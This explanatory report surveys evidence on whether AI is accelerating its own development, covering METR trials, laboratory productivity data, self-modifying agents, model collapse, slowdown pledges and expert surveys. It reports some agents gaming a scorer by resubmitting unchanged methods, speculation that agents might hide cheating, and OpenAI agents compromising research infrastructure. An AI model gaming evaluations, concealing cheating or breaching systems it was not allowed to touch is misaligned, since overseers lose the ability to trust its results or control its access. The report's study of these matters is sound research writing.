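With the last figure, the estimated 9 percent would already be enough. That isn't good evidence that acceleration has begun, because the 9 percent is probably too high and research effort may also have grown faster than threefold. But the conclusion "not yet" depends on which of the widely differing published estimates is used.

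Another way of estimating the middle factor gives a result less favourable to an intelligence explosion. Older research on the trade-off between training a model and running it suggests that one extra index point is equivalent to having 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. The effect on total research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. Even at 30 percent, that share would have to be just over half to reach the threshold. Nobody outside the laboratories knows the actual share, although OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

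The calibration needs several other assumptions. It treats growth as steady, although a laboratory whose use of AI researchers grows a hundredfold in half a year is unlikely to fit that description. It also assumes that efficiency and computing power are interchangeable at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues' results contradict. Cunningham and colleagues describe the whole exercise as very rough, and they ask laboratories to publish figures that would improve it:

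| Figures they ask for | What these would help to estimate |
|---|---|
| Computing power used to train models since 2024 | How fast algorithmic efficiency is growing |
| Staff by seniority, with researchers separate from engineers | How fast human research effort is growing |
| Spending over time on experiments and on running AI for research | The weight of each input, and whether experiments are a bottleneck |
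| Total research spending, with an index of input prices | The growth of research effort, as a check on the other figures |
| The share of technical advances that AI produces | How much AI contributes to its own improvement |

Laboratories could supply most of these without revealing how their models work, but some of the figures might help competitors.

### What human research cannot show about AI researchers

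Even complete historical data would mostly describe research done by people. To use such data, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiments into a single measure of research effort, and assume that new ideas are equally hard to find for every kind of effort. Someone who thinks that AI researchers would exhaust the easy discoveries faster than people, or see possibilities that people overlook, can reject this assumption and still accept all the historical figures.

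When effort and efficiency both grow steadily, past data can also be used to estimate only the return to research, not the two parameters that determine it. A duplication parameter of 0.2 and a harder-ideas parameter of 0.1 give a return of 2, and so do 0.8 and 0.4. But with full automation and no other bottleneck, the exponent on growth would be 1.1 in the first case and 1.4 in the second. The same data are therefore compatible with a mild acceleration or a much sharper one.

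There is also no reason to assume that AI researchers would have the same duplication parameter as human teams. Identical copies might share blind spots, and AI researchers run on chips that could otherwise run experiments, whereas hiring a person uses up no chips directly. Human research teams have grown two- or threefold a year, but automation might multiply research labour a thousandfold in a short time, far outside the range in which anyone has estimated these parameters.

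The effect of researcher quality is even harder to infer from historical data. Whitfill and Wu treat all labour as the same and assume that AI contributed none before 2025, so their data can't be used to estimate how much a more intelligent researcher adds. The productivity surveys cover people working with AI, and their results may not apply to AI working alone.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories test some of this directly by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. This would be expensive, so they propose using AI labour instead of human labour. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. However, managers can answer from experience only about the kinds of staff and chips they have already had.

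## Experiments on AI systems that do research or improve themselves

In an experiment, researchers can decide who gets AI help, or leave an AI to work alone, and compare the results. This partly avoids a problem with the historical data, which mostly describe people working without AI.

### People working with AI

The calibration for 2026 relied on staff estimates of how much AI helps them. A randomised trial from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, shows how wrong such estimates can be. The trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), recruited 16 programmers to complete 246 tasks in large open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers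 defined each task beforehand, so AI could not make them look more productive just by producing longer code.

The tasks took the programmers 19 percent longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their working time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed the cut had been 20 percent. Economists had predicted a cut of 39 percent, and machine-learning experts 38 percent.

Screen recordings showed that, with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. They also knew these projects so well that the AI had little to add. Becker and colleagues cautioned that AI might still save a lot of time on new or unfamiliar projects.

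The slowdown itself is now mainly of historical interest. The trial ran from February to June 2025, and the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in a code editor. METR (2026) reported on a second trial, begun in August 2025, with newer tools and more than 800 tasks:

| Trial and participants | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 programmers | 19 percent longer | 2 to 39 percent longer |
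| From August 2025, 10 of the same programmers | 18 percent shorter | 38 percent shorter to 9 percent longer |
| From August 2025, 47 new programmers | 4 percent shorter | 15 percent shorter to 9 percent longer |

The confidence intervals for both later results include zero, and METR considers both results unreliable. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they held back some tasks for the same reason. For example, if a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI, and AI cuts five of them to two hours but doesn't speed up the rest, it saves 40 percent of the total time. If the programmer submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will find no saving. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this selection worse.

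METR thinks AI probably sped these programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it cannot say by how much. Critics can therefore no longer cite the 2025 slowdown as evidence about current tools, but no reliable measurement has replaced it.

In the first trial, tasks took 1.19 times as long with AI as without it, but the programmers thought they had taken 0.8 times as long, so they overestimated their speed by about half. Nobody knows whether laboratory staff who report a fourfold gain are making an error that large, but if they are, the true gain is about 2.7-fold.

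### Research with a fixed goal and a quick score

Other experiments let AI do the work alone. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company runs on each new model before release. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3×, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52×. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

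AI clearly became much better at this job in under a year, but the result doesn't mean that AI research as a whole could go 52 times faster. The speed-up depends partly on how slow the original code was, and these gains end when the code approaches the limits of the hardware. The human figure is also for reaching a fourfold speed-up, so it is little evidence of how far the same researcher would get in a week.

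Anthropic also had a group of Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, which is how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. An AI agent here is a language model that can run programs and carry out tasks with many steps. The score measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, although people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, where a laboratory would need the methods to work.

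*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and submitted the trained model to a separate program for scoring. It could then read the other agents' results and code before trying again.

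The score was a geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so an agent that closed 90 percent of the gap to perfect performance on two benchmarks but made no progress on a third scored zero. For all ten problems, the top method also improved the model's results on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

The comparison with people is less convincing, because the agents could repeatedly see their scores and revise their ideas, while the human researchers could not. Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers, each with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, to spend up to eight hours developing an idea. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the problems. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

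The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would typically be about two and a half standard deviations too high. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison between agents and people.

In a fairer comparison, 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own starting point. All of the agents had read a survey of earlier research, much of it by people, so the experiment tested only whether they needed a person to choose the starting point. The agents apparently did not need one for problems that have a large literature and can be scored quickly.

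The agents also sometimes cheated. Chen and colleagues confirmed this in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result, but agents that tried harder to hide their cheating might have been more successful.

In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct all ten behaviours in an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best training data brought the model to 65 percent on an automated behaviour test. The released version reached 72 percent after Anthropic's full training. The experiment resembles the process in Good's argument because one AI helped to train a more capable one. But Sonnet 5 improved the other model's behaviour rather than its ability to do research, so the experiment did not test whether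 gains in research ability compound.

### Open-ended research

In these experiments people supplied the goal, and agents could usually learn within hours whether a method had worked. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a research question without a score to maximise. The questions were the central ones from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about how to detect changes in the data given to a model that works on tables.

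For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, chips for experiments and access to the web. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission. On a scale from 1 to 6, one agent's paper got a 2 and the other's got a 1, both clear rejections.

Engineering did not hold the agents back. They reviewed the literature, fixed crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The agents' first ideas were also reasonable and resembled the ones the authors had started with.

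The agents tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets. When the ideas did not work at once, the agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never returned to them. A reviewing program that they could consult never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision, and they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection, one agent reported that it had finished. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

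Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's software for running agents. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake by using up its $3,000 in just over two days, but its paper had many of the same weaknesses.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement will happen soon. They released the reviews and the material from the paper that is now public so that others can check their interpretation. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have disqualified them regardless of the graders' opinions.

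The results apply to agents from mid-2026, and better ones may succeed. In earlier trial runs, the same model had produced worse papers without extended reasoning. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited the model's ability to do AI research. They plan further tests with Claude Opus 5 and other newer models.

Nobody has established how much AI progress depends on the kind of judgement these agents lacked. Anthropic accepts that people are still better at choosing problems and recognising dead ends, but argues that major new ideas come years apart and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents that are good only at well-defined experiments could still speed up most of the work.

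The historical evidence is less favourable to this argument. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the past gain in algorithmic efficiency to two changes, one of which was the switch to transformers. AI agents that only refined existing designs might have missed both, though nobody has tested this.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little time and computing power, as in making a finished model run more efficiently, and less with new model designs, which take much more of both to test. The difference matters because an agent needs good judgement about which ideas to try first when each trial takes a month and thousands of chips, but not when it can try a hundred ideas in two days.

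Some research results can't be checked reliably. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that agents working on AI safety could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Research on making AI more capable has some protection against this because a bad idea should eventually produce a worse model, though a laboratory may find that out only after paying for the training run.

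### Programs that rewrite themselves

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, a theoretical system that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible for most real changes. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system that tests each change instead.

Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program that lets the model read, write and run code. The agent examines its own results on a coding benchmark, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own program. The system then tests the new version on the benchmark and, if it can still edit code, adds it to an archive of earlier versions. The next agent to modify comes from this archive. Agents with high scores and few descendants are more likely to be picked, but any version can be, because a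 change that brings little benefit at first may lead to a better one later.

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves better editing tools and ways of handling long inputs. The language model stayed the same, as did the rules for choosing which agents to modify and which to keep.

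Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all of the changes, so improved agents never modified themselves. It did worse than the full system, which is direct evidence of a feedback loop in which better agents made better improvements. It is not evidence that the improvement would accelerate or continue indefinitely. All of the gain came from making better use of one fixed model. Newer models have since come close to perfect scores on SWE-bench, according to Anthropic, so training new models has raised scores by more than this self-modification did.

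*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), uses the performance of whole lineages of agents to guide its search.

Kirgis and colleagues had less success when they asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the software around their research agents. The model could learn from records of the pilot runs, but it had no benchmark like the one in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. It made sweeping changes based on a single case, and none seemed to solve the main problems.

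AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves other programs rather than itself. A person supplies a program and an automatic way of scoring it. Google's Gemini models propose changes, a computer runs and scores each new version, and the better versions serve as examples for the next round of proposals. The Gemini models and the scoring method stay fixed.

Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method. AlphaEvolve also improved job scheduling in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources.

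AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini, the model it runs on, so this is a case of AI helping to build its own successor. It made one operation used in training 23 percent faster, which shortened the whole training process by 1 percent. But the operation accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time, so even an instantaneous version would have saved no more than about 5 percent.

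### Training on a model's own output

Neither the Darwin Gödel Machine nor AlphaEvolve retrains the language model it runs on. Some critics think an AI that retrained itself on its own output would get worse, which is known as model collapse. Rare material disappears first. If one text in a thousand contains a certain fact, a random sample of 1,000 texts will miss it about 37 percent of the time. A model trained only on a sample that misses the fact may never learn it, and later models cannot recover it from that model's output.

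In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in Nature that a small language model became steadily worse at predicting real text when they trained each generation on text produced by the one before. The decline was much smaller when they kept a tenth of the original data in every round.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in the same year that the result depends on whether the new text replaces the old data or is added to it. In their simple mathematical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each generation's output replaces the earlier data. If the output is added to the existing data, each generation adds less error than the one before, and the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's error. A laboratory that keeps its original data can therefore avoid the kind of collapse that Shumailov and colleagues found.

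Keeping the old data prevents decline, but for a model to improve itself, something has to separate its good output from its bad. Yunzhen Feng and colleagues found that filtering a model's output before training on it could prevent collapse even when the filter made mistakes. They tested this on a mathematical problem and on summarising news articles.

Chen and colleagues' agents are a more recent example. Their rules barred them from copying a stronger model, and 74 percent of their methods used text produced by the model being trained. The best methods still improved that model's behaviour, and benchmark scores showed which methods worked. Tests and proofs can provide a similar check in programming and mathematics, so model collapse is a weak objection to self-improvement in those fields. The objection is stronger where a model has only its own judgement to rely on, as Kirgis and colleagues'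 agents often did when deciding whether an idea was worth pursuing.

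## What AI laboratories observe in their own work

Laboratories can observe AI helping with full-scale research on the models they plan to release, something no experiment has reproduced. However, they choose which figures to publish, and outsiders can rarely check them.

### Code and staff productivity

Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Tom's Hardware noted that nobody had audited these figures. Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

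More code doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Some of the extra code is also work that nobody would otherwise have done, so it doesn't save the time a person would have needed to write it. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

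Human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Claude now reviews proposed changes too. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website.

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much AI increased their output, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would make AI as valuable to the company as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. The post calls that very unlikely, and Anthropic itself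 expected the true gain to be somewhat lower than fourfold.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that a staff survey it cited provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the framing was poor, and earlier METR research had shown that people are bad at answering such questions. By October, staff using Anthropic's strongest internal model reported an average gain of about twelvefold in informal polls, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Nobody has found, however, that Anthropic's models are improving nearly twelve times as fast.

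The two can be consistent if computing power matters more than labour. Suppose that staff labour accounts for a third of research effort and computing power for the rest, and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 1. Making labour twelve times as productive would then raise research effort only about 2.3-fold.

### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research that Claude "leads". InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) describes such research as work in which people supervise only the general direction. The share rose from 1 percent in March to 26 percent in August. Anthropic rated the work with its own models, so any tendency they have to overrate Claude's role would inflate the index. Such a share can also jump when many tasks move from "helps" to "leads"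 at about the same time, even if Claude's contribution to each has grown only a little.

The futurist Ramez Naam points out in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that, in the same data, Claude completed no research tasks fully autonomously. It collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of the tasks, but people remained involved in all of them.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the company's research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents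 could replace. An agent can spend a whole day on an experiment that a good researcher would not have run.

Over six months, AI agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI was running more experiments per researcher than at any time since records began in January 2025, but it also had much more computing power, so AI may not account for all of the increase.

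Naam estimated from OpenAI's data that agents working without help could complete tasks of up to roughly 15 minutes before their success rate fell below 80 percent. On METR's benchmark, Mythos Preview reaches the same success rate on tasks of about three hours. Real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, which is a good reason not to treat benchmark results as measures of research ability.

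However, the 15-minute figure probably understates how useful the agents are. A researcher who corrects an agent once during an eight-hour task may still save most of a day. The figure matters more for full automation, which would require agents to complete long series of tasks without correction.

### METR's time horizons and Epoch's index

METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, about an hour and a half for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that.

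METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. Its January 2026 update put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and Anthropic has since given a figure of roughly four months. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, predicts that the pace will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of spending on computing power. On this view, part of the faster growth came from a rapid increase in reinforcement learning, and that increase cannot continue for long.

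The measure has also reached its ceiling. METR estimated Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, but it considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the measure cannot show whether progress sped up again later in 2026.

The Epoch Capabilities Index has no such ceiling at present. Its top score began rising faster in 2024 and then grew by about 14 or 15 points a year until 2026. By a rule of thumb that Naam takes from Epoch, five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, so fifteen points a year correspond to three doublings, or one every four months. The two measures therefore show much the same trend on different scales, though it looks like steady progress on the index and like an explosion in time horizons. Both show that progress sped up in 2024, and neither shows a rate that kept rising afterwards.

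### Whether the pace has doubled

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI assistance doubles the pace of AI progress. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident in this judgement than before, because its tests were becoming too easy for its models.

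According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the unpublished version of the report was less certain still, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found a figure above two plausible. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports its tests of the model, Anthropic found no sustained doubling attributable to AI. The card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

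In November, METR published the most thorough outside check so far. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025, using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results:

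| Estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Central estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Much of the disagreement with Epoch's steady trend arises because the indexes include different models. METR had scores for three stronger models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 but had not released. The lower figure for all developers is harder to interpret. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

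METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but would not explain why it has lasted. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace has exactly doubled, AI alone would then produce a 1.8-fold speed-up, slightly short of the threshold.

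Readers cannot check the 80 percent figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it "hard to say exactly how much" AI was helping. METR accepts no payment for such work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that members of METR's team disagreed with one another on some points.

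On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by July. Five days later, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the company based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on its observations of current ones. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

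The doubling is evidence that the feedback from AI to AI research is now large enough to matter, which few measurements had shown before. Even if confirmed, it would not establish that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because Anthropic's computing power kept growing throughout and a process can double in speed once without accelerating further.

### Arguments that the loop is weak

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is improving AI but writes that a takeoff requires a closed loop in which each model brings a larger improvement than the last, without losing efficiency. He thinks friction will break these conditions, so that progress looks more linear than exponential in retrospect.

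One source of friction is that agents are good at improving a single score, but a leading model has to be good at many things at once. A change that improves the model slightly on one task can easily make it worse at another. Lambert estimates that more than 90 percent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance.

Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running more agents. A researcher can usefully direct three or four of them, and some people can direct 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. He argues that AIs assigning the tasks will soon run into the same problem, because similar models tend to propose similar ideas. He adds that people will keep deciding who gets expensive computing power, although he considers this a smaller obstacle.

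Naam calculates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The lower figure is close to the gap in the less favourable version of the 2026 calibration, in which each index point added about 3 percent to research effort and self-sustaining acceleration required 15 percent.

Naam published his argument in September, before METR's assessment. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* lists the lack of any sign yet of faster AI progress as one of Naam's reasons. That reason has become much weaker, at least for Anthropic. His other reasons, diminishing returns and the growing resources needed for each advance, do not depend on it. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also find that each unit of progress has taken more resources than the last, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

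The staff polls allow a rough check of whether the loop has strengthened. The reported productivity gain rose from fourfold in March to twelvefold in October. If Anthropic's models improved at about twice Epoch's 14 points a year, they gained about 16 points in those seven months. That threefold rise works out to about 7 percent per point, no higher than the 9 percent in the calibration. This is weak evidence because the two polls used different methods, but it does not suggest that each point now helps research more than before.

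### Anthropic's case that the loop is strengthening

Anthropic bases its case on what Claude can do with less supervision. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged which tasks succeeded, and changes in the mix of tasks can also affect the rate.

Anthropic also tested Claude's research judgement. It found 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. A second Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared Claude's choice with the researcher's. It preferred Claude's choice 51 percent of the time for Anthropic's best model in November 2025 and 64 percent for its best model in April 2026. Because Anthropic selected moments when researchers had chosen poorly, the result doesn't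 show that Claude has better judgement than they do. The rise between models is more informative because every model faced the same moments.

Anthropic also argues that progress would compound even if Claude never learned to choose good research directions, because people could concentrate on the small share of work that requires this skill. That claim is too strong, because in Tadepalli's model the gains compound indefinitely only if the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking.

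The writer Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Noahpinion, expects the share to shrink quickly. He compares AI research to mathematics, where models went from failing at simple sums to solving major open problems in about three years, because people could check the answers and let the models practise thousands of times. The comparison fits tasks such as speeding up code much better than work on a new training method whose value becomes clear only after months at full scale.

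METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or experimental compute that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. Two of the economists who produced the 2026 calibration similarly write in a note for METR that the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

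### Whether laboratories would slow down

Chalmers thought a lack of motivation was the thing most likely to prevent an intelligence explosion. Laboratories did slow some of their work in 2026, and the results show how hard it is to slow progress even after deciding to.

On July 20, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August it imposed further restrictions on Astra, a model with possibly critical hacking abilities. In the following week, OpenAI's computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent. Other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing power, so the total fell by only about 2 percent. A restriction on one model can leave a laboratory doing nearly as much research as before, though perhaps on less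 promising models.

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown and mandatory safety rules. In June, Anthropic had said it would slow down only if its leading competitors verifiably did the same. It went further on November 30, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in the main training of its next model, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

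The delay is hard to verify because only Anthropic knew the original date. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that nobody outside the company can tell when the training starts either. It still argues that Anthropic did postpone something, because the company's October prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime, and Google released four new models between mid-October and November 18.

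Anthropic has also begun waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, with an exception for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days. Such a rule would set a minimum time between generations, which in Ord's analysis can turn growth towards infinity into exponential growth. The three unreleased models in METR's assessment finished training one or two months apart, so a wait of 60 to 90 days could slow the cycle considerably, while a 14-day wait would slow it much less.

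Noahpinion doubts that slowing down would prevent an intelligence explosion if one is possible. Halving the pace of progress in 2026 would only delay an explosion due in 2028 until 2030. But this assumes the explosion begins at a fixed level of capability. If it depends on how quickly each model can help build the next, a waiting period could slow the explosion as well as delay it.

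## What experts expect

Laboratory data cannot yet settle whether AI progress would keep accelerating once AI did most of the research. Surveys can measure how much informed people disagree about this, but they cannot establish whether it would happen, because no respondent has seen it happen.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times with nearly identical questions, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Many of the questions concern "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines outperform people at every task.

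One question presents an argument for an intelligence explosion. If AI systems do nearly all research and development, it says, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. The full wording adds that within five years this feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster. Researchers then say how likely the argument is to be "broadly correct". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the answers from the 2016 round:

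| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100 percent) | 12 percent |
| Likely (61–80 percent) | 17 percent |
| About even (41–60 percent) | 21 percent |
| Unlikely (21–40 percent) | 24 percent |
| Quite unlikely (0–20 percent) | 26 percent |

Half of them leaned against the argument and 29 percent leaned towards it. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, compare the median answers in three rounds:

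| Median answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Chance that AI is vastly better than humans 2 years after HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that AI is vastly better than humans 30 years after HLMI | 50% | 60% | 60% |

Opinion may have changed in ways the first row doesn't show. The 2016 median was at the very bottom of its range, so opinion could have moved some way towards the argument without the median reaching the next range. Only 299 of the 2,778 people in the 2023 survey answered the question in that row.

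The other two rows fit Chalmers's "within decades" much better than Bostrom's fast takeoff. In 2016 the median respondent also gave a 20 percent chance that global technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80 percent chance within 30 years. But these questions cover only the period after HLMI, and AI might automate AI research long before it can do every other job. A researcher who expected an explosion to produce HLMI and then level off could give a low probability for the two-year question.

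In 2023, respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an even chance of arriving by 2047, compared with 2060 in the 2022 survey. Their answers about an intelligence explosion hardly changed, so they seem to have revised when they expect AI to reach the human level but not what they expect to follow.

The dates also depend heavily on wording. The 2023 respondents gave an even chance of HLMI by 2047, but an even chance of automating all occupations only by 2116, according to Rose-Hulman's *Thousand Authors*, a set of class slides on the survey. A machine that outperforms people at every task should be able to do every job, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify. Respondents might also answer quite differently if the question about the explosion argument were reworded.

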